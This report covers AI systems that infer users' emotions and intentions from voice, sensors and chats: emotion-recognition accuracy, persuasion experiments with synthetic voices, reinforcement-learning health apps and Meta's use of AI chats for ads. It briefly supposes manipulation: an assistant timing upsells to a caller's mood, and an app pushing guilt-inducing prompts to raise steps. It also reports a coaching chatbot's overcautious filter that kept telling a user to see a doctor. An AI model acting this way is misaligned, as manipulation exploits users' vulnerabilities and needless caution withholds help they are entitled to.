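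Newer recognisers learn from data which qualities of the sound to use. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes one family of them, emotion2vec, which learned general patterns from 262 hours of emotional speech without labels and was then trained on labelled examples. Its developers have not published which languages and cultures those hours cover, or how much of the speech was acted, so it is hard to predict which speakers it will misread.

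The system can then change what it says, how it says it, or when. Suppose a man calls his broadband company and talks fast and loudly. An assistant that estimates a 70% chance that he is frustrated might skip the pleasantries, speak more slowly or pass him to a person. An assistant with a sales target might use the same estimate to delay offering a more expensive package until he sounds calmer.

In some voice assistants, one program transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. The language model gets no information about the speaker's tone unless a separate recogniser passes it a label such as "probably frustrated". Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used this setup without a recogniser in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, so GPT-5 received only the speaker's words.

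Other assistants use a single model that takes audio as input and produces audio as output. Such a model can respond to a trembling voice without labelling the user's state, which may make the reply quicker and more natural. But this also means that the user or an auditor has no separate estimate to inspect, correct or switch off.

A model that can respond to tone doesn't necessarily behave differently in a spoken conversation. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) compares spoken and text-only versions of 38 scripted conversations on subjects such as bereavement, loneliness and suicide. By the seventh turn, 58% of the spoken replies and 63% of the text-only ones accepted a request to act as a companion or stand in for a person in the user's life. The difference is about two scripts, so speech had little effect on this kind of compliance,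 which was high in both versions.

### Combining voice, text and behaviour

Designers can combine signals early or late. In early merging, one model receives the words, the sound and the record of behaviour together, and can learn how they interact, for example that cheerful words in a flat voice may be sarcastic. It needs training examples in which all the signals come from the same moment. In late merging, separate models each produce an estimate and a final step combines them. This is easier to build and still works when a signal is missing, as when someone types instead of speaking, but the final step relies on an assumption about how the signals relate.

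Take an invented app that estimates whether a user is stressed. Before it considers any signals, it puts the chance at 50%. The user's text alone suggests a 30% chance, their voice 70%, and their late-night use of the app 60%. Suppose the signals are independent, meaning that among stressed people, and likewise among calm people, one signal gives no clue to the others. The app can then convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiply:

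odds of stress = (0.3/0.7) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 1.5

probability of stress = 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 60%

The text and the voice cancel out, so only the late-night use changes the estimate. The starting figure of 50% has no effect because it corresponds to odds of 1. If only one user in five were stressed and the signals carried the same weight, the app would also multiply by starting odds of 0.25, giving odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

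Assuming that the signals are independent is often a mistake. For example, voices may sound strained late at night whether or not the speaker is stressed. The table gives invented records for 100 stressed and 100 calm users.

| | Of 100 stressed users | Of 100 calm users |
|---|---|---|
| Voice sounds strained | 70 | 30 |
| Uses the app late at night | 60 | 40 |
| Both, if the signals were independent | 42 | 12 |
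| Both, in the records | 56 | 28 |

The top two rows give the 70% and 60% in the calculation. If the signals were independent, a strained voice late at night would mean odds of 42/12, or 3.5. But the records include many calm people who sound strained at night, so the correct odds are 56/28, or 2. Multiplying 2 by the odds from the text gives odds of 0.86, or a 46% chance of stress instead of 60%. If the app offers a breathing exercise whenever the chance is above 50%, this user gets one only because the app wrongly assumes the signals are independent.

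Counting the same evidence repeatedly causes a larger error. If the app ran two more recognisers on the same recording and each also returned 70%, multiplying in their odds would raise the estimate from 60% to 89%, even though the user had said nothing more. A joint model can learn how much the signals overlap if its training examples include enough people who are calm at midnight.

### Accuracy with actors and in everyday speech

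Some published accuracy figures for speech emotion recognition are above 90%, but these come from tests on recordings of actors. A standard test, EMO-DB, consists of 535 recordings that ten German actors made in 1999. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* reports that one large speech model, WavLM, identifies the emotion in 92.67% of the recordings and a smaller model in 83.14%. All ten actors speak the same ten sentences, so every sentence in the test also appears in the training data. Accuracy is typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower on unfamiliar sentences.

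The TIM-Net design recognizes emotion in speech much more accurately on some sets of recordings than on others. According to *EmoHRNet* (2025), it scored 92% on RAVDESS, in which 24 actors speak with different emotions. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) notes that the speech in RAVDESS consists of just two sentences. TIM-Net scored 72% on IEMOCAP, which contains twelve hours of dialogue between pairs of actors, some of it improvised. On EMOVO, a set of recordings by six Italian actors, it scored 92%, while the human listeners who checked the recordings got 80% right. The software may have done better than people partly because it had learned how those six actors perform.

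Many researchers rely on datasets of acted emotion even when they have everyday uses in mind. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a review of the field, found that 64% of the papers it covered used at least one of six popular datasets, four of which consist of acted emotion.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available emotion recognisers on real appointments. A version of emotion2vec scored 55.4% on unweighted accuracy, which gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. The study was a small pilot, and the range of uncertainty around that score was 42.5% to 67.7%. The same recogniser scored from 24.2% to 90.6% depending on how the team counted.

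The high figures come from scoring each emotion separately. If 5 clips in 100 are angry, a recogniser that never reports anger is right about anger 95% of the time but useless for finding angry people. Yeung and colleagues concluded that the recognisers were poor at detecting the less common emotions. An assistant meant to notice distress needs to detect those emotions.

Differences between groups of speakers are harder to measure. EMO-DB has only five men and five women, so one unusual actor can shift the result for a whole sex. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) offers a better basis for comparison, with 41.6 hours of speech from 200 actors, and examines how well human listeners recognise emotions in speakers of different genders and age groups. These speakers are still professional actors, though, and a recogniser that is equally accurate for male and female actors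 could still misread older patients or people with an unfamiliar accent, which its overall accuracy would not show.

The labels are also a problem. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that accept speech, draws on 28 acted collections and 7 recorded in everyday settings. The acted recordings are usually labelled with the emotion the actor meant to express, and the everyday ones mainly with the emotion listeners perceived. A recogniser could therefore match every label and still be wrong about what a speaker felt.

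### Whether expression reveals what someone feels

Psychologists have argued about this gap mainly in relation to faces. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 findings on facial movements and emotion, and challenged the common view that particular expressions reveal particular emotions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the review set four criteria for inferring an emotion from an expression. For scowling and anger, reliability means that people scowl whenever they are angry, and specificity means that they rarely scowl otherwise. The pattern must also generalise across people and situations, and there must be valid evidence that the person was angry.

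Scowling is an unreliable sign of anger. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl only about 25% of the times they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not angry, for instance when concentrating.

Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 25 of those 100 and in 45 (5%) of the other 900. They are then angry in 25 of the 70 moments when they scowl, so a scowl raises the chance of anger from 10% to 36%. That is useful, but software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

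Even actors express the same emotion with different facial movements. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, published in 2021, analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial patterns. Viewers' judgements also changed when they could read the scenario, so what a face appears to show depends partly on what the viewer knows about the situation.

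Other researchers find more consistent patterns in facial expressions when they study more than a few stereotyped ones. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, from 2024, used 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they were shown. Their facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of the feelings they reported. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, also from 2024, found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures.

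These two results answer different questions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) say in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers often confuse three questions: how people's faces move when they feel something, how accurately observers infer the feeling, and how observers respond to the expression, whatever the person feels. Agreement across cultures about what a smile means is evidence about observers, who could also agree about a fake smile. The video study bears more directly on feelings, but an average pattern across tens of thousands of videos can be real and still be too weak to show what one person is feeling at a given moment.

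The critics seem right that software shouldn't treat an expression as a direct measure of a feeling, though expressions do seem to carry information, as their opponents argue. Most of this work is about faces, so software that infers emotion from voice needs its own evidence, but the same four criteria apply to a raised voice as to a scowl.

Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions emotion has. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025), theories propose from two to 27, and the two with the widest support are how pleasant a state is and how activated the person is. An assistant that estimates that a user is "agitated and displeased" is therefore relying on better-supported concepts than one that estimates that the user is "jealous".

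### Whether a voice changes what people do

An AI system can accurately read a user's state, or forecast their choice, without changing what they do. To test whether reading a user's state gives an assistant more influence, researchers would need to run a randomised comparison in which the assistant acts on its estimates for only half of its users.

The trials described here tested simpler things, such as whether the assistant speaks or which voice it uses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites research in which adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. This result is a reason to doubt that attentiveness automatically produces influence, though listening well is a different skill from timing a sales offer.

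Studies comparing voice with text have had mixed results. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2025), 212 people interacted with an assistant that recommended a camera. People liked the brand more after hearing a voice whose emphasis suited what they already knew than after reading text. They also perceived the voice as more human and more personal, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the difference. The experiment measured attitudes to the brand and did not test whether people would buy the camera.

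Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, found the opposite for requests to use personal data. They described imaginary apps, including one for booking rides, to 343 people in Britain and gave each person a written or spoken request. People said they were less likely to accept the spoken requests, which the team linked to the greater mental effort of listening. People also choose differently when they hear options than when they read them. Bocconi University's *When Voice Guides Our Choice* similarly suggests that this is because listeners have to remember the options, while readers can look back and compare them.

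In a second experiment, with 594 people, Leschanowsky and colleagues altered the speed of the words "Accept" and "Decline" in the spoken request. Their speech software predicts how long each sound should last, so they could stretch a single word without changing the rest. The changes shifted answers towards acceptance, although the effect was harder to control than they had expected.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-5 changed people's stated beliefs more than conversations about an unrelated topic did, in both text and audio. Only 32 people took part in the standard text version and 24 in the audio version. The team collected data from some groups at different times, and the audio participants could also read a transcript, so the results don't establish which medium is more persuasive.

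Experiments that keep the medium the same and change only the voice give clearer evidence of influence. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked 101 people to choose between pairs of meals. When an older synthetic voice read out one meal and a more natural voice read out the other, people tended to pick the one in the more natural voice, a small to medium effect. But they ranked the presentation as the least important of seven influences on their choice. The older voice was also much slower, at 100 words a minute against 150 and 180 for the others, so people may have picked its meals less often partly because they were harder to take in.

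*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger effects for synthetic female voices in Mandarin. An authoritative tone raised the share of people choosing the option the researchers were promoting from 22.7% to 77.3% when the assistant answered questions, and from 2.9% to 61.7% when it helped with shopping. The paper describes the second change as an increase of more than 2,000%, a figure that is so large mainly because few people chose the option to begin with. In percentage points, the two effects are similar, at 55 and 59. The study had only 36 participants and used a laboratory task, so its results are a poor guide to what a shop could achieve.

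*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real selling, with five randomised experiments covering 123,946 chatbot sales calls. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one, and statements worked better than questions. How old the voice sounded made no overall difference. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the city and the day of the week, so no voice was best for everybody. This gives sellers a reason to personalise the voice, but they could do so using customer records and the day of the week, without analysing anyone's emotions.

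*The Sound of Persuasion* found that the effect of a voice also depends on context in politics. AI agents phoned 4,300 people and argued for a political position, using the same instructions but a randomly chosen male or female voice. The two were equally persuasive overall, but only female voices became less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the largest trial of voice and text over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The instructions for the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive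 changed both its intonation and what it said, so the trial can't separate the effects of sound and wording.

People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Because people were randomly assigned a version of ChatGPT, the version caused the difference in time. Part of the gap between text and voice may be because listening takes longer than reading, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two voices.

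Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages faded with heavier use. At high levels of use, neutral-voice users socialised less with other people than text users did, and reported more compulsive use of the chatbot.

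These comparisons are less reliable than the difference in minutes. The version of ChatGPT affected how long people used it, so matching people on time partly undoes the randomisation. Someone who typed for six minutes a day may differ in temperament from someone who talked for six minutes. The heaviest users were also the loneliest at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. The trial did not assign them to use ChatGPT more, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

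## Health apps that time their prompts from sensor data

Researchers who build health apps routinely test whether a system's estimate of a person changes what that person does, which few studies of screen-watching assistants or voice analysis do. People who install a walking app usually want to walk more, the app openly prompts them to, and a phone or wristband counts their steps afterwards.

### The parts of a just-in-time intervention

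A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses current information about a person to decide when to offer support and what kind. Qian, Walton and colleagues, in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2022), divide it into parts. Decision points are the moments when the app could act. Tailoring variables are the facts it uses to choose, and the options are the prompts it can send, usually including no prompt. A decision rule determines which option the app chooses given those facts. The designers aim to change a near-term outcome and expect that change to improve a long-term one.

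The table compares HeartSteps, a walking app for inactive adults, with a programme for smokers described in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*.

| Part | HeartSteps | Programme for smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Five times a day, chosen by the user | Every two hours while awake |
| Information | Movement, location, weather, time | The stress the person reports |
| Options | A short walk, a brief movement, or no prompt | An easy coping technique, a harder one, or no prompt |
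| Near-term outcome | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Use of coping techniques in the past hour |
| Long-term outcome | Lasting physical activity | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 |

A simple decision rule might be to suggest a walk if the user has been sitting for an hour and it isn't raining, and otherwise to send nothing. A good rule prompts the user at moments of high uplift, when a prompt would add steps they would not have taken anyway.

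### Randomising every moment

Most trials assign each person once, either to the treatment or to a comparison group. A micro-randomised trial assigns each person again at every decision point, often hundreds of times. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a prompt in a given situation:

effect = average steps after a prompt − average steps without a prompt

Both averages come from moments of the same kind, such as lunch breaks.

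In an invented trial, ten people each have 100 decision points, for a total of 1,000. The app skips 200 because the person is driving or already walking. Half of the remaining 800 fall at lunchtime and half in the evening, and the app has a 50% chance of sending a prompt at each one.

| Situation | Steps after a prompt | Steps without a prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunchtime | 400 | 320 | 80 |
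| Evening | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Both together | 290 | 250 | 40 |

The prompts add 40 steps on average, but the whole increase comes from those sent at lunchtime. If the app stopped sending evening prompts, it would keep the whole benefit and interrupt people half as often.

Comparing average step counts can be misleading if the chance of a prompt depends on the situation. Suppose the app sends prompts at 80% of lunchtime decision points and 20% of evening ones. The average is now 356 steps after a prompt and 208 without one, but most of this 148-step difference is because people walk more at lunchtime anyway. Analysts correct for this by giving more weight to the rarer combinations, such as an evening with a prompt. They can do this because the app recorded the probability of sending a prompt at each decision point.

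The result measures the effect of one more prompt on people who already receive the others. The same prompt might have less effect in an app that sent twice as many.

### What HeartSteps found

The first HeartSteps trial, which became the standard example of the method, followed 44 adults for six weeks. At each decision point, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes and a 30% chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement. Otherwise it sent nothing. It never sent a suggestion if the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving, was walking or had just finished a walk. Users could also switch suggestions off for up to eight hours.

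People took an average of 253 steps in the half hour after a decision point if they got no suggestion, and 35 more (14%) if they got one, though the margin of error just included zero. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, while suggestions to move briefly had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but the effect shrank as the weeks passed.

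An extra 35 steps per suggestion, at about three suggestions a day, adds up to roughly 100 steps, or a minute of walking. The app tailored its wording to the weather and the person's location, but sent or withheld suggestions at random. Because the app sent no untailored messages for comparison, the trial tested whether suggestions work but not whether tailoring improves them.

### Algorithms that learn when to prompt

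The second version of HeartSteps used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to favour those that earn more. The reward was the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes. If the algorithm estimated a 70% chance that a suggestion would increase a person's steps, it sent one with a probability of about 70%. Because sending remained partly random, researchers could still estimate the suggestions' effects.

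In *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), seven of the first eight participants walked more with the app's suggestions than they had during a week without them, and the average gain was 125 steps per half hour. There was no comparison group, so some or all of the gain may have come from joining a walking study rather than from the suggestions.

An algorithm can seem to have learned a person's habits when it has only followed chance patterns. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, checked for this in the records of 91 HeartSteps users. They re-ran the algorithm on simulated users whose response to a suggestion did not depend on a particular factor, such as location, and counted how often it appeared to find a pattern anyway.

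For 39 of the 60 users with enough data, the algorithm's forecasts differed consistently depending on how much the person's recent step counts had varied at that time of day. That was more users than in any of 500 simulations. Location also passed this test, though only 12 users had enough data. App use did not, although the designers had expected it to matter. The algorithm had apparently learned something real about its users, but the analysis doesn't show whether they walked more than they would have with randomly timed suggestions.

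*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week trial with 168 people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression. An algorithm chose the type and timing of daily texts for one group. A second group received randomly chosen texts, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% in the algorithm group, 1.6% in the random-text group and 3.9% in the weekly-question group.

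These figures probably overstate the algorithm's benefit. Its group started lowest, at 3,197 steps a day, and finished at about 3,800, while the random group went from 3,698 to about 3,760, so the two ended up almost level. The algorithm also sent a motivational message 91% of the time, compared with 76% in the random group, so some of the gain could have come from sending more messages.

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a far larger trial at Google. They randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days in 2024. Three groups received one extra message a day, in the morning or the afternoon, from a library of about 155. The software picked messages at random for the first group and used a fixed rule for the second, based on people's survey answers about their obstacles to exercise.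 For the third, an algorithm chose the messages and learned from the change in people's steps over the 24 hours after each one. The fourth group got only Fitbit's standard notifications. The table shows how the change in daily steps differed between groups.

| Comparison | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages vs no extra messages | +296 | +210 |
| Learned vs random messages | +218 | +147 (not significant) |
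| Learned vs survey-based messages | +238 | +135 (not significant) |
| Random vs no extra messages | +78 (not significant) | +63 (not significant) |
| Survey-based vs no extra messages | +58 (not significant) | +75 (not significant) |

The learned messages clearly beat simple reminders in the first month. The researchers had chosen four comparisons in the second month as their main test, and none was significant, meaning that chance could easily produce differences of that size. The learned messages still beat no extra messages in that month, but that comparison was not one of the four. The trial was designed to detect differences of 200 steps, so a smaller lasting advantage over random messages remains possible. The January 2026 commentary *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* gives the advantage over random and fixed messages as 200 to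 300 steps after both one and two months, which overstates the two-month result.

The group without extra messages walked 390 more steps a day in the first month, perhaps because spring was coming or because its members had joined a study. The group with learned messages walked 676 more, so more than half of its increase would probably have happened without the messages.

The results cover only the 57% of participants who met the entry conditions and kept supplying enough data, of whom 86% were women. The personalisation was also less immediate than the term "just-in-time" suggests, because the algorithm relied most on facts that don't change from day to day: people's step patterns before the study, their weight and their age.

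The survey-based messages did no better than random ones, although they followed an established theory of behaviour change. Messages about physical surroundings were the least popular, partly because they relied on people having pavements or stairs nearby. The survey-based method sent more of these messages than the other methods. People's answers to a one-time question about their obstacles were a poor guide to what would help them on a particular day.

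### Coaches built on language models

An algorithm that picks messages from a library can account for a user's sore foot only if somebody has built in a way to record it, whereas a chatbot that uses a language model can ask about it. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) built an iPhone app in which a chatbot named Beebo talks with users about their goals and constraints, reads their Apple Watch data, helps them write a weekly exercise plan, and writes their notifications. When rain spoiled one participant's plan to walk, the conversation led to the idea of walking around a shopping mall.

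The team randomly assigned 54 people to use either Bloom or a version without the language model for four weeks. The simpler version had the same kind of weekly plan and the same lock-screen garden that grew as people exercised, and it sent standard notifications on the same schedule. Across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months. Every participant had an app, was paid and gave long interviews, so the trial can't separate the apps' effect from that of taking part.

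The language model did not visibly increase activity. The increase in daily steps was 692 smaller with Beebo than without it, but the margin of error runs from about 1,540 fewer to 150 more. Steps seemed to hold up better from week to week with Beebo, though that difference could also be chance. Beebo's users reported a larger rise in the belief that their activity was good for them, at 1.2 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.8 for those without it. Jörke and colleagues think such changes in attitude may help people stay active later, which a four-week trial could not test.

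Other evidence on these coaches is limited. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of 13 studies, found only three that measured activity objectively and two that followed people over time. In a newer trial using the My Heart Counts app, participants receive a week of AI-written messages matched to how ready they are to change and a week of generic step reminders, in random order (Stanford University, 2026). Comparing each person's two weeks makes small differences easier to detect, but a week is short, given how quickly the effect of HeartSteps' suggestions faded.

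### From a prompt to better health

People stop noticing a signal they receive often, an effect psychologists call habituation. Prompts are also a burden, and an irritated user may mute or delete the app. The HeartSteps team had planned on about two suggestions a day, but in early testing people missed roughly one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat. The team raised the average to three so that people would see two. This made sense for the experiment, but for some users it would have meant an extra interruption.

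*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomised trial with 93 students, also found that texts may increase steps but that the benefit declines with time. Lee and colleagues suggest that their algorithm's reward contributed to the decline in their trial, because it counted only the next 24 hours. Suppose an insistent message adds 100 steps a day until the user mutes the app after two weeks, while a milder one adds 40 steps a day for two months. The insistent message adds 1,400 steps in total and the milder one about 2,400, but an algorithm that counts only the next day's steps will select the insistent one.

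Favourable ratings and time spent in an app are weak evidence that its prompts worked. In the Fitbit trial's exit survey, 11% of respondents who had received no extra messages still rated the customisation of the messages favourably. Bloom's users spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the comparison group but were no more active.

Even extra steps may not improve health. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day. A count that stops after 30 minutes would miss that drop, whereas the Fitbit trial's monthly averages would include it. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that how people feel about exercise is a better predictor of whether they keep exercising than short bursts of activity are. The third version of HeartSteps will therefore measure success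 by users' feelings about activity, and will pair walking suggestions with something pleasant.

*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* summarises a 12-month trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) that compared an automated app that sent personalised notifications with a programme led by human coaches. Of the 183 people assigned to the app, 16.9% lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 20.0% of the 185 assigned to coaches. Among those whose blood sugar was in the prediabetes range at the start, 26.9% in each group lowered it by the target amount. More people finished the app's programme (64%) than the coached one (50%). The app therefore did about as well as human coaching, which is expensive and hard to offer widely. But everyone received a full programme, so the trial can't show how much the timing or wording of the notifications contributed.

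### Agreed goals, unwelcome means

A user who agrees to walk more has not necessarily agreed to be shamed into it, compared with their neighbours or interrupted at dinner. An algorithm rewarded only for steps would send guilt-inducing prompts if those produced the most steps. Matthew Jörke, who led the work on Bloom, told Stanford University that commercial health apps often treat coaching as an optimisation problem, in which the app prescribes a workout plan and the user is expected to follow it.

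Designers have responded partly by giving users control. HeartSteps let people choose when it might send suggestions, and let them pause the suggestions. In the diabetes trial, patients helped design the texts, and participants could end them by replying "STOP". These controls work best against annoyances that people notice, and offer less protection against a message that works by making someone feel slightly worse about themselves.

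Designers can also limit what the algorithm can send. In the Fitbit trial, behavioural experts wrote or approved every message, so the software could learn which one to use but could not produce a harsher one. A language model writes new text each time, so experts cannot approve it in advance. Bloom instead ran its chatbot's messages through filters that detected and rewrote harmful ones. In tests the filters caught at least 96% of harmful examples, but some users found them overcautious. One was tired of being told to see a doctor whenever she mentioned feeling unwell.

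Bloom also instructs its coach to draw out people's own reasons for exercising and to offer choices, an approach taken from counselling. Many participants liked the lack of pressure. Others wanted more pressure, and one complained that the AI "was talking me out of doing the work". A coach could therefore reasonably ask people how hard they want it to push.

The plan for the third HeartSteps is to change how people feel about walking as well as whether they walk. That may serve users better than a reward for steps, since a person who enjoys walking needs fewer prompts. But it is harder for users to notice that an app is changing their tastes than to notice a suggestion to go outside. Telling them what a prompt is for and what triggered it would help them judge it. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* reviews dozens of such programmes,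 and only one study had included the reason for a prompt in the prompt itself.

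## Meta's use of AI conversations to select ads and posts

Meta uses what people tell its chatbot, Meta AI, both to answer them and to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. For example, a question about where to walk on Saturday can affect which posts and advertisements someone sees. Meta (2025) announced the use of conversations for this purpose on 1 October 2025 in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, and the change took effect on 16 December. At the time of the announcement, more than 1 billion people used Meta AI every month.

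### From a chat about hiking to an ad for boots

Meta gives the example of a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking. Meta may conclude that the user is interested in hiking, just as it would if they had posted a video about hiking or liked a hiking page. The user might then see suggestions for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for hiking boots. Meta uses spoken chats as well as typed ones, though the announcement does not mention estimating a speaker's mood from their voice.

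According to Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company estimates people's interests and preferences from their AI chats, as well as from what they post, what they look at and for how long, what they buy, where they are, and what other businesses report about them. To place an ad, the system starts with the audience the advertiser wants to reach, then looks for people in it who might be interested. A bootmaker might ask for adults in Colorado, and Meta would find the likely hikers among them. The bootmaker doesn't need to see anyone's chats, and Meta says in the policy that it never sells users' information.

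Chats could be valuable to this system because other evidence of what people want is scarce. In an engineering post about GEM, a large model it uses to improve its ads, Meta (2025) explained that people interact with ads billions of times a day but that meaningful signals, such as clicks and purchases, are very sparse. Someone who has never clicked on an ad for boots may still tell a chatbot about a hiking trip. In *Meta will tap AI conversations to personalize ads, raising new privacy questions*, the market research company EMARKETER considers such conversations a stronger signal than likes or follows because they show what a person is considering at that moment. This is plausible, but EMARKETER offers no measurement to support it.

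Meta's example, inferring that a user is interested in hiking, is more modest than the intention economy that Chaudhary and Penn predicted. They feared a market in people's plans, such as a plan to buy boots before a trip on Saturday. Meta's policy is worded broadly enough to cover both.

### Photos and recordings from smart glasses

Meta AI is also built into the company's smart glasses. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Meta would use conversations held through the Ray-Ban Display glasses for ads. Meta's announcement doesn't mention the glasses, but the policy covers "AI at Meta", the company's collective name for its AI products. Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* explains that this includes the AI features on the glasses, and that the prompts Meta collects can include "questions, messages, media and other information".

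If a hiker wearing the glasses looks at a signpost and asks Meta AI where the path leads, the prompt includes both the spoken question and the picture of the signpost. The policy therefore allows Meta to use both to select ads. The same applies to a video that the wearer asks the AI about.

Meta's policy is less clear about photos and videos that the wearer takes with the glasses and never shows to the AI. Among the inputs to ads, it separately lists content that people provide through Meta's "camera feature", their camera roll settings and Meta's voice features. That wording is broad, but it doesn't establish that Meta searches every recording from the glasses to select ads.

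The policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user. For example, if a man asks the chatbot to suggest a present for his sister, who has taken up climbing, Meta may collect information about her even though she never saw the conversation.

### What Meta leaves out

Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on what they tell Meta AI about their health, politics, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. But its policy says that specially protected information people choose to provide is used to personalise Meta's products, "but not to show you ads". This wording would allow a conversation about depression to affect the posts in someone's feed.

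Meta's software also has to recognise sensitive conversations before it can exclude them, which is hard when subjects are mixed. Someone who asks for a flat trail because their knees hurt has talked about both hiking and health. In its announcement, Meta doesn't explain which parts of such a chat it would use. The Washington Times (2026) suggested that Instagram users might see political ads that mirror what they say. Meta's exclusion of political views should prevent the most obvious cases, but a question about rents or bus fares could interest a campaign without stating a political view.

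The list also omits subjects that people might consider just as private, such as debt, divorce and loneliness. People in these situations may be unusually easy to influence.

Meta doesn't use conversations from before 16 December 2025, according to MacRumors (2025). The update didn't change how Meta treats encrypted conversations, according to TechYes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*, a copy of a report by The Verge. But Meta can use one-to-one chats with Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Messenger.

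Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and said it hoped to extend it everywhere. The EU, the UK and South Korea were exempt at first. Proton, which sells privacy products, attributes the exemptions to strong privacy regulation and still listed all three as exempt in July 2026.

### What users can control

People who use Meta AI in the other regions cannot opt out. They can make some smaller choices.

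| What the user does | What changes |
|---|---|
| Adjusts ad preferences or feed controls | The ads and posts they see, but Meta still uses their chats |
| Keeps WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, Meta's tool for linking accounts | Meta AI chats on WhatsApp don't affect their other Meta accounts |
| Types instead of speaking | Meta gets no voice recording but can still use the chat |
| Stops using Meta AI | Meta gets no new chats from them |

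If a person links their accounts, a chat on WhatsApp can affect the ads they see on Instagram. Avoiding Meta AI altogether may also be hard because, according to The Washington Times, Instagram's search bar counts as part of it.

### Meta's case and the complaint against it

Meta argues that the change will show people more of what interests them and less of what doesn't. It also presents the change as a continuation of what it already does, since likes and follows have long shaped people's feeds and many people expect this. Roytburg reports that Christy Harris, who leads Meta's work on privacy policy, called it a "natural progression".

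The comparison with a like works well for hiking, because a chat about trails reveals little more than a like on a page about trails, and most people would rather see ads for boots than for something they will never buy. It works less well for more private subjects. People choose what to like knowing that others may see it, but they may ask a chatbot about a failing marriage because nobody else is listening. The linguist Emily Bender warned in the same *Fortune* article of an "illusion of privacy".

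On 30 October 2025, 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate and make Meta suspend the plan. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), they argue that the practice is deceptive and unfair.

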